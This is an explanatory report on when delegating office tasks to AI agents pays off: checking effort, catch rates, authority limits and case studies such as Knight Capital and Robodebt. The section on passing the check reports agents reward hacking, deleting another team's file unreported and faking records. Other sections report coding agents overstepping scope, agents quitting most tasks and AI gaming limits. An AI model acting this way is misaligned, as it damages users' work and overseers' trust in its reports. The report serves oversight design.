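A catch rate depends partly on the checker's effort, and the checker bears little of the company's loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what a rational worker would do. The worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent on checking its output. In the symbols used above, the probability of success is

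(1 − d) × (1 − e_H) + d × (1 − e_A) + d × e_A × c(s) × (1 − e_H)

and the cost is

(1 − d) × h + d × [a + k(s) + e_A × c(s) × h].

The catch rate c(s) and the cost of checking k(s) now depend on effort. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

The success equation has three terms, one for each way a task can end well: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. The $456 above comes from the same equations with d = 1 and c(s) = 0.9.

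Workers weigh what they personally gain from success and lose from failure against all the effort the task takes. The employer usually has more at stake in the result but bears only part of the burden of that effort. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in how much they delegate, so they do best by delegating always or never. A slight change in circumstances can therefore switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Huang and colleagues find that good checkers delegate and check, while poor checkers do the task by hand if they are quick at it and delegate without checking if they are slow.

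Similar jumps appear when the worker's personal stake varies instead of their skill. Suppose changing bank details by hand takes the clerk $5 worth of effort, and a check takes $20 worth of effort and catches 90% of errors. The clerk also personally loses something when a mistake happens, such as a bonus.

| Clerk's personal loss from a mistake | Clerk's best choice | Company's expected cost per change |
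|---|---|---|
| Below $500 | Delegate without checking | $4,000 |
| $500 to about $1,930 | Do it by hand | $2,005 |
| Above about $1,930 | Delegate and check | $456 |

A clerk who stands to lose $400 does better by skipping a check that would save the company more than $3,500, even if the clerk is not lazy and does not overrate the agent. In an extension of the model, workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate more and do more damage to the employer's results.

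A more accurate agent can also leave the company worse off. Suppose a mistake would cost the clerk $600, and the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The clerk's expected cost of delegating a change without checking it then falls from $12 to $9. Making the change by hand costs the clerk $11 on average in effort and risk, so the clerk switches from doing that to unchecked delegation, and the company's expected cost per change rises from $2,005 to $3,000. Huang and colleagues find the same effect among workers who are quick at a task but poor at checking.

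One of their remedies is to pay people for each check the employer can observe. A bonus of about $13 per check would be enough to get the clerk with $400 at stake to check. This works only if the employer can tell whether someone actually checked or just ticked a box.

### How many errors people catch

Employers had trouble keeping human supervisors of automated systems attentive long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a common solution in automated factories and aircraft was to make operators write a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which little happens.

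That limit applies only loosely to an office, where a clerk can review a batch of changes and then do something else. Her point about skill applies more closely. People lose skills they do not use, so someone who only supervises gets worse at noticing problems and at taking over. After a year of approving an agent's changes, the clerk may have forgotten how particular suppliers write. The catch rate would then fall, and the clerk would redo the caught cases less accurately. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a recent commentary, applies her argument to people who oversee agents in office work.

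Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human supervisor has no good basis for deciding which decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". It is less of a problem for bank details, because a telephone call can show whether they are correct, however the agent reached its answer.

Huang and colleagues show how an employer could estimate a catch rate from ordinary records. They used data on clinicians who had diagnosed patients from chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. Across 38 cases, one clinician was right in 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI was right in 36.8%. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The clinician also took about a third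 less time with the AI.

With a catch rate that low, delegating a change of bank details would cost about $3,650 even with the $20 check. But the estimate is very fragile. With only 38 cases, one patient makes the difference between 36.8% and 39.5%. Huang and colleagues present the estimate as an illustration of their method, and reading X-rays is very different from telephoning a supplier.

#### How much one person can oversee

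Catch rates also depend on how much work each person has to check. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from organisation theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. They ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. They expect the answer to vary with the task, since critical work justifies closer and more expensive oversight than routine work.

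This rough calculation is for an office that handles changes of bank details for many companies. It assumes, as Huang and colleagues often do, that each extra minute of checking catches the same share of the remaining errors. If 40 minutes catches 90% of errors, one checker working eight hours a day would get the following results.

| Changes checked per day | Minutes for each | Catch rate | Expected cost per change |
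|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 90% | $456 |
| 24 | 20 | 68% | $1,302 |
| 48 | 10 | 44% | $2,272 |

At 48 changes a day, the office would do better to have clerks make the changes by hand, at $2,005 each. Its checking cost per change would also fall from $20 to $5, which might be mistaken for an improvement. The table leaves out fatigue, which would probably make the longer lists even worse.

An office can measure its own catch rate by planting errors. If it mixed 20 false requests into a year's changes and the clerk caught 18, the true rate would probably be between 68% and 99%, well above the 51% needed to break even. But a clerk will be more alert when one request in six is false than when only two a year are, so the test is likely to overstate the usual catch rate. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop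 trusting the computer.

### Proofs that a machine can check

For some work, checking now takes much less effort. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, in a form another program can check step by step. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

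The saving is even clearer in mathematics. Experts needed months to verify the original 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete formal proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. That proof is 13 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, but nobody has to read it because a program called Lean checks every step.

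In the formula, k is close to zero and c is close to 100%, so the agent's error rate matters much less. An agent that fails nine times out of ten can still be useful if the checker rejects the failures and each attempt is cheap to run.

But a proof guarantees only what its theorem states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the October proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of computer. The proofs show that the programs will not crash under those conditions, but not that they give the right answers. Someone also has to check that the theorem expresses what the user wants.

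The accounts office could benefit from payment software with a proof that it never pays the same invoice twice or exceeds the approved amount. But no proof can establish that a letter came from the supplier. If proofs become easy to produce, firms will probably delegate more programming and more of the office work that already follows exact rules, but few additional unusual requests or renegotiations.

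### Passing the check without doing the task

METR found cheating, also called reward hacking, in GPT-5.6 Sol. Such cheating makes checking less reliable because it produces the errors that the check is worst at finding.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, the average rates over 25 scenarios were 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one of the cases. An agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. This work would have passed a check of the amount of free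 space.

With differences this large, the choice of model may matter as much as the choice of task. But the rates depend on the scenarios, so an accounts office cannot assume that 0.8% of its own cases would involve cheating. Rates were much higher when Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks that involved attacking computer systems. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up the answer online. The pass rate therefore greatly overstated the models' ability, since they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

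Telling agents not to cheat helps, but it does not stop all cheating. In the same study, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and with four models the instructions led to more cheating in some cases. Asking an agent about its conduct afterwards is not a dependable check either. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the Institute's study cheated and that, when asked about it later, they called it wrong less than half the time. The Institute used another AI model to detect cheating and treats its rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

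Rejecting bad work may not stop other agents from repeating it if they can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any examples to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An office that keeps a shared record of its agents' past work might benefit from removing the rejected cases.

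If the company also automated the check on bank details, cheating could undermine it. Suppose the agent has to call the supplier and record the answer, and the clerk spends the 40 minutes reviewing the agent's records. If the agent records a call it never made, the file looks complete. If a quarter of the agent's errors were of this kind, and the clerk caught none of them but 90% of the others, the overall catch rate would be 67.5%, and the expected cost per change would rise from $456 to about $1,350. The clerk can avoid this problem by making the call, because the agent cannot alter what the supplier says.

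## How much safety do limits on an agent's authority add?

A check prevents a loss only if somebody notices the error. A limit can work even when nobody does, because a capped account will not pay out more than the cap. Limits can reduce how often harmful actions happen, how much damage each one does, and how long the damage continues. As a rough formula,

expected yearly loss = F × S × D.

F (frequency) is the number of harmful actions in a year, S (size) is the damage each one does per week, and D (duration) is the number of weeks before it stops. In the bank-details example, an unchecked agent gets two of the year's 100 changes wrong. If each wrong account number diverts $50,000 a week for four weeks, the loss is 2 × $50,000 × 4 = $400,000 a year, or $4,000 per change, as before. Halving any of the three terms halves the loss, but some ways of halving them prevent far more useful work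 than others.

### Fixed scope

A fixed scope sets out what the agent may work on and what it must leave alone, which mainly reduces how often harm occurs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents overstep on harmless requests. In one test, the user asks for help tidying a folder that holds two junk files, some project files and the only backup of a system's passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup. A later test, *SNARE* (2026), found that agents overstepped in about one in five harmless tasks.

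Stating the scope of a request makes an agent less likely to overstep it. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code, running one model, on 76 tasks. It never overstepped when the request stated the scope, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when they removed that statement. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they varied the tasks more widely.

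A written scope is only an instruction unless software enforces it. The 2025 Understanding AI article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes coding agents that can open files in only one folder, or that run on a separate virtual computer. People must still handle cases outside the scope. If the accounts office lets its agent approve only invoices that match their orders, clerks still handle 1,000 of the 20,000 invoices a year, which is 5% of the cases but a larger share of the work because the exceptions take longest.

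### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. This limits the size of any harm, because the agent can damage only what it can reach, and can limit its duration if the access expires with the task. Understanding AI argues that least privilege is easier with agents than with employees, because a company can start a fresh copy of the agent for each task, while an employee needs access for a week's varied work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as harder, because agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant broad access from the start. Both could be right, since narrowing access is easy only once somebody knows what the task needs.

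In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested permission limits on 600 written requests from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighting each permission by risk. Restricting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access. Adding a small model that read each request and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4%. But about 21% of tasks then lost at least one permission they needed, roughly twice the maximum Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions the model wrongly removed, and it measures the reduction in access rather than in harm.

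An accounts office may do better than this, because it repeats the same few tasks and can write out the permissions for each by hand. How permissions are narrowed also matters. *SkillScope* (2026) examined add-on packages that give agents new skills. Deleting the functions that allowed excessive actions made the agents much less useful, whereas restricting how agents used those functions stopped 88.6% of the excessive actions and kept all 249 test tasks working.

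Training can make an agent use less of the access it has. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use no more authority than its task required. Uses of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%.

### Spending and rate caps

Capping how much an agent can do limits the size of a loss, and is the simplest way to deal with a worst case. The $8 million loss described earlier required the agent to replace all 400 suppliers' account numbers at once. Suppose the office lets it change at most five a day. An agent that went wrong the day before a payment run would divert five payments, or $100,000. If it had been going wrong for 20 working days, it would divert 100 payments, or $2 million, which is still less than the $5 million loss that the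 owners could not survive.

This cap would delay almost no legitimate work, because the office normally changes about two account numbers a week. A cap on approving invoices is harder to set. If the company pays suppliers $8 million a month, the agent has to approve about $400,000 in invoices on an ordinary working day, and a cap much below that would delay valid ones. So caps are most useful where an agent normally does far less than it could if it went wrong. Researchers do not seem to have measured how caps change the harm agents do or the work they complete.

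### Separation of duties

Companies can also split an action between two parties so that neither can complete it alone. This makes harm less frequent, because both parties would have to fail. With the earlier 2% error rate and 90% catch rate, 0.2% of changes would be wrong and still go through.

Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after delegating work without separating the duties. Nick Leeson traded for the bank in Singapore and also effectively ran the back office, which records and settles trades. An independent back office would probably have reported his losses to London, but Leeson could hide them in an account he controlled, and they eventually reached £827 million. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a 2026 essay by Diomidis Spinellis, notes that the inquiry blamed managers for failing to understand the work, separate the duties, set up controls and act on warnings, rather than blaming delegation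 itself.

An agent that can edit supplier records, approve invoices and send payments has the same combination of powers as Leeson, and one convincing forgery could misdirect it. Using several agents does not necessarily reduce this risk. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority, which adds agents that can each act alone, from separating it, which increases the number that must act together. If two agents can each change bank details, a forger needs to deceive only one of them. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that separates authority, in which an agent that prepares a letter cannot send it and no agent can grant itself permissions.

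The closest measurement of how much safety a second party adds comes from simulated hospital work. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents write radiology records from documents that were sometimes misleading. When permissions were the only limit, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. Fixed rules applied before each action lowered this to 16.7%, but the difference could be due to chance. Adding a second AI model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%, about a third below the starting rate.

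The agents still completed about as many tasks correctly, because they could revise an action after a block. But about two-thirds of the blocks stopped actions that were fine, and in a real hospital each would require another attempt or take up somebody's time. Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the cases with misleading documents ended in a serious error. The checker read the same documents as the agent, so both could accept the same plausible false statement, and replacing the checker with a stronger model did not reduce errors further. When bank details need checking, a clerk who telephones the supplier would probably add much more safety than a second agent that reads the same forged letter.

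Dividing work among specialised agents also creates new failures when the agents coordinate badly, and these may outweigh the gain, as Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*.

### Staged and reversible actions

Staging means letting an action take effect gradually or after a delay, with a way to undo it. It reduces the duration of any harm, and also its size if the first stage is small. Software teams often release a change to 1% of users first and restore the old version if something breaks.

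The accounts office could send $100 to a new account and hold the rest until the supplier confirms that the $100 arrived. A typing error would then cost $100 instead of $200,000. A forger would also confirm the payment, so the confirmation has to come through a contact the company had before the account changed. Staging delays the full payment, which may matter a good deal to a supplier short of cash. Some actions, such as signing a renegotiated contract, have no small first stage. As with caps, there seem to be no published measurements of how staging affects agents' safety or usefulness.

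### Stopping to ask

An agent that stops when unsure can reduce how often harm occurs, provided it recognises that it is unsure. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and risky tools. Telling agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the situations in which they must quit raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

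Some models became safer by quitting most of their tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet, which made the largest safety gain, quit 72% of them. At that rate, clerks would get back 14,400 of the office's 20,000 invoices. GPT-5 quit only 12% and still became somewhat safer. Bonagiri and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so agents would presumably quit less often in ordinary work.

Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three products that were more permissive overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs and completed about as many tasks. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

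Asking for approval also uses up people's attention, and reviewers become less reliable as the number of requests grows. The Understanding AI writer often did not understand the commands that a coding agent submitted for approval, got tired of the requests, and gave the agent blanket permission to run many common commands.

### Limits for the five tasks

In the accounts office, a reasonable set of limits might look like this.

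| Task | What the agent may do | What people keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | Approve matching invoices up to $10,000 each and $500,000 a day, with no access to bank details | Mismatches and larger bills | Clerks still handle the slowest cases |
| Changing bank details | Draft a change to one supplier's record, up to five a day | Calling the supplier and releasing the change | Most of the labour saving |
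| Tracing a discrepancy | Read one supplier's records in every system and draft a correction | Posting the correction | A few minutes of review |
| Judging an odd request | Search the supplier's past messages and put a payment on hold | Deciding whether the request is genuine | Some honest requests wait |
| Renegotiating | Look for other makers and forecast costs, without contacting anyone outside the company | The talks and the signature | Most of the task |

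Under these limits, the agent can still do most of the work of matching invoices and tracing discrepancies, but very little of the work on bank details, because the telephone call takes most of the time. Limits therefore tend to remove the largest share of the agent's work on the tasks where an error would do the most damage.

Once the agent may approve only matching invoices, ordinary rule-based software could do most of its job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, because the alternatives may carry less risk.

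### Agents as officials

Organisations limited their employees' authority in similar ways long before they had software. Early in the twentieth century, Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as a system of offices, each with set duties, the authority to carry them out, and rules limiting that authority. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and officials keep written records and apply general rules that they can learn. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine, and describes officials as giving up discretion in return for stability and less personal responsibility.

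An official's fixed competencies resemble an AI agent's scope and permissions, and passing a difficult case to a superior resembles an agent stopping to ask. One proposal in AI safety therefore treats AI agents as a new kind of official. Each agent would fill a post with defined tasks, train in the rules of that post, and receive wider authority only from a superior. The argument is that bureaucracies already direct many intelligent people with their own aims towards a common purpose. Posts also stay the same whoever fills them, so an organisation could replace an agent without redesigning the work.

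The main objection is that able insiders game bureaucracies. Managers pursue promotion, or their own department's targets, even when this harms the organisation. Robert Moses was never elected to office, but he controlled much of New York's public construction for decades because he understood the rules of its agencies better than the people supervising him. A very capable AI system may also be able to get around bureaucratic limits.

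The proposal's defence largely concedes this, saying that the structure suits many narrow agents that improve gradually and work on separate parts of a problem, but that its value for controlling a far more capable system is unclear. The structure still suits an agent that only matches invoices.

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggests that public bodies' usual oversight, with approvals at set times, will only partly suit agents. A yearly review may be enough for a clerk whose habits change slowly, but not for an agent, even a narrow one, whose supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

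### The dispute over whether limits are enough

Understanding AI is optimistic that companies can manage agents the way they already manage people who may have aims of their own, with restricted access, reviews and gradual release. Agents would do routine work while people make the larger decisions. This caution need not slow a company much, since building a factory takes months and reviewing an agent's blueprint might add only a week.

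Critics doubt that companies will keep the limits in place. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned in 2024 that organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to competitors that did. The factory example is a weak answer to this concern for office work, where a change of bank details takes effect in minutes and checking it may take longer than the rest of the task. People can also loosen limits for convenience. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, admitted to overconfidence about autonomous agents.

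An agent may also have access that nobody intended to give it, as when Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that wider access always require explicit authorisation, instead of carrying over from permissions set at deployment. But Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing each agent separately can miss permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that only summarises suppliers' letters can in effect change bank details if another agent acts on its summaries. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence one another, but has so far only illustrated the method with an example.

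Agents also sometimes treat a limit as an obstacle to finishing the task, as Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe in *AIs as Modern Genies*.

Those who think limits make delegation safer have the stronger argument when the task is narrow and software enforces the limits. A cap of five changes a day limits the damage no matter how badly the agent misreads a letter, as long as the agent cannot alter the cap. The evidence that limits add safety is much weaker when they depend on an agent's judgement or on a second model reading the same documents.

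It is harder to say whether companies will keep their limits, because nobody seems to have published a record of how a company's limits changed over a year or more of use. The argument about commercial pressure therefore rests mostly on reasoning and anecdotes. The six agencies' guidance, which ASIS International quotes, advises starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and warns that risks become harder to predict and contain as organisations widen agents' authority. The accounts office could record each time it raises a cap or adds a permission, who approved the change, and whether anyone had looked at the agent's errors first.

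## Which errors grow into disasters?

Most office errors cost about as much as expected, like the $50 for a mismatched invoice. A few cost much more, either because they set off other failures or because the same mistake recurs thousands of times before anyone stops it. Sociologists have studied chains of failures closely since 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They have studied repetition less, though it may matter more for office work.

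### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, who classified routine and non-routine work in 1967, examined the Three Mile Island accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but staff had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a control room light suggested it had shut. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly minor, but Perrow argued that nobody could have foreseen the combination and that the operators could not have understood it while it was happening.

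Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways the operators did not foresee. An assembly line has linear interactions instead, so everyone can see which stations a stoppage will hold up. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene. A university is loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over a sick professor's class. Perrow expected a system with both properties to have a serious accident eventually, however well people ran it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

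The chart below shows some of his placements, as listed in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) and the essay *Theorizing about organizations*.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices, motor vehicle departments | Universities, military expeditions |

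Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Because the system is complex, operators need the freedom to respond to surprises. But they must also all follow a set plan at once, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion. Perrow thought no organisation could do both.

He also thought safeguards could add to the danger. A backup device is one more part that can interact with the others. Williams and Yampolskiy mention two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that gave conflicting readings and further confused the operators. People may also take less care when they know there is a backup, and managers may use the extra margin of safety to run the system faster. In the accounts office, a clerk might stop phoning suppliers once a second agent was checking changes to bank details.

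According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow judged that the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion were serious failures of management, and that the technology had not made them inevitable.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In 1991 Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's reply, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, described organisations, including American air traffic control and the navy's aircraft carriers, that ran complex and tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. La Porte and Consolini answered Perrow's management problem by arguing that authority can shift between people. On a carrier, the crew follows rank in quiet periods, but when many aircraft are landing, the people with the most relevant skill make the decisions.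 Long training gives them the same priorities, so their separate decisions fit together.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes other habits of these organisations. They study near misses as well as failures, and they practise combining familiar actions in new ways so that they can improvise in an emergency. He argues that in high-risk work, the people and the AI system together must function as such an organisation. Few offices that buy an agent will do the training this requires.

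Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, including some that involved safety measures, although the absence of accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the high-reliability view. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the station so that commanders would know whether a lost signal meant an attack. If the bomber had hit the station, the result might have looked very much like an attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, although the worst accident had not happened.

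The dispute is hard to settle because a believer in normal accidents can always say that a safe system has not run for long enough. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by taking time into account. An organisation may start out highly reliable, but a good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from written procedures. An emergency then requires close coordination that they no longer practise. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an inevitable accident matters little in practice if it would take longer to happen than the system will last.

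Critics also complain that Perrow gave no way to measure his two dimensions, so an analyst can decide after an accident that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled. Williams and Yampolskiy call the classification of coupling "nebulous" and rate it on only three levels. They add that complexity depends partly on the observer, since a process that baffles a beginner may seem simple to an experienced operator. Anyone forecasting accidents with AI agents will have the same trouble, because nobody has much experience of operating them.

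### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 shows how Perrow's kind of accident can happen in ordinary business software, though it did not involve a modern AI agent. Knight was a broker whose trades made up about 10% of trading in American listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets.

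The fault built up over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. The technician installing it missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

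On August 1, seven of the servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept trading after it had filled a customer's order. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

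None of the earlier changes was dangerous by itself, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. The system was so tightly coupled that the attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. And Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A high-reliability organisation would have treated the earlier loss as a warning about all its systems. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case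 under a rule on controlling access to the markets.

Knight therefore fits both theories. For anyone setting limits on an agent, the most useful detail is that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. An automatic stop would have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to foresee how Power Peg might restart.

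### Robodebt and the repeated mistake

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used conventional automation to check what welfare recipients had earned, did enormous harm. Yet a welfare office doing such checks resembles the agencies in the safest corner of Perrow's chart, because the steps are simple and the work can wait a week.

The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. Its scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on this "income averaging", which gave inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law.

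Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and received benefits for the other six months. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, when they earned nothing. The department then sent a notice, and the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

A pilot of Australia's Robodebt scheme began in April 2015. By late 2016, the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. *Final report of the Royal Commission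 into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

According to the Senate figures, the average false debt was about A$4,000. That was a lot for someone on benefits, but no single case would have looked like a disaster to an official. Together, the wrongful recoveries far exceeded the $200 million financial threshold for a disaster used earlier, though the scheme would not count as an AI disaster because it involved no agent.

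#### Why nobody stopped it

The mistake was fairly easy to discover. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but kept using income averaging until November 2019. People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many tribunal decisions that rejected the method. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the scheme kept using averaging for everyone else.

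The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists other reasons. The government had rushed the scheme, and officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether it was legal. The ombudsman and other oversight bodies did not effectively hinder it. The commissioner also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

After a court ruled against the method in late 2019, the government reduced the averaged debts to zero. It also reached an A$1.2 billion settlement with victims, The New Daily (2023) reports. It had planned for the scheme to save A$1.5 billion. The scheme cost its agencies A$971 million, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

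The harm from a repeated mistake is roughly

cases per week × share that are wrong × loss per case × weeks until somebody stops it.

Neither of Perrow's dimensions appears in this formula. Robodebt's steps were easy to understand, and officials had more than four years to intervene. But at 20,000 notices a week, the scheme could have reached 433,000 people in 22 weeks, so an appeals process that took months and corrected one case at a time had little chance of keeping up. The people who could have stopped the whole scheme were also counting on its savings. Anyone making a forecast for a task like this therefore has to consider who can stop the whole process and whether they would want to.

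### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a checklist. For each thing an AI system controls, an analyst estimates how soon its output takes effect, how visible the system's workings are, how often people look at it and how easily they can correct it. The analyst then reads the risk of a system accident from a table adapted from Perrow's chart.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
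|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Where the risk is medium or higher, they recommend simplifying the system around the AI and adding central control. Robodebt would score "low" in this table, but another part of their method would probably have caught it. They ask how much damage a hostile person could do with the same controls, and recommend human oversight wherever that damage could be large. Someone who could send a debt notice to any welfare recipient could do a lot of damage.

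It is easy to underestimate how harmful an error could be. One estimate was that a robot vacuum cleaner could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. A note added later described a similar robot that had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

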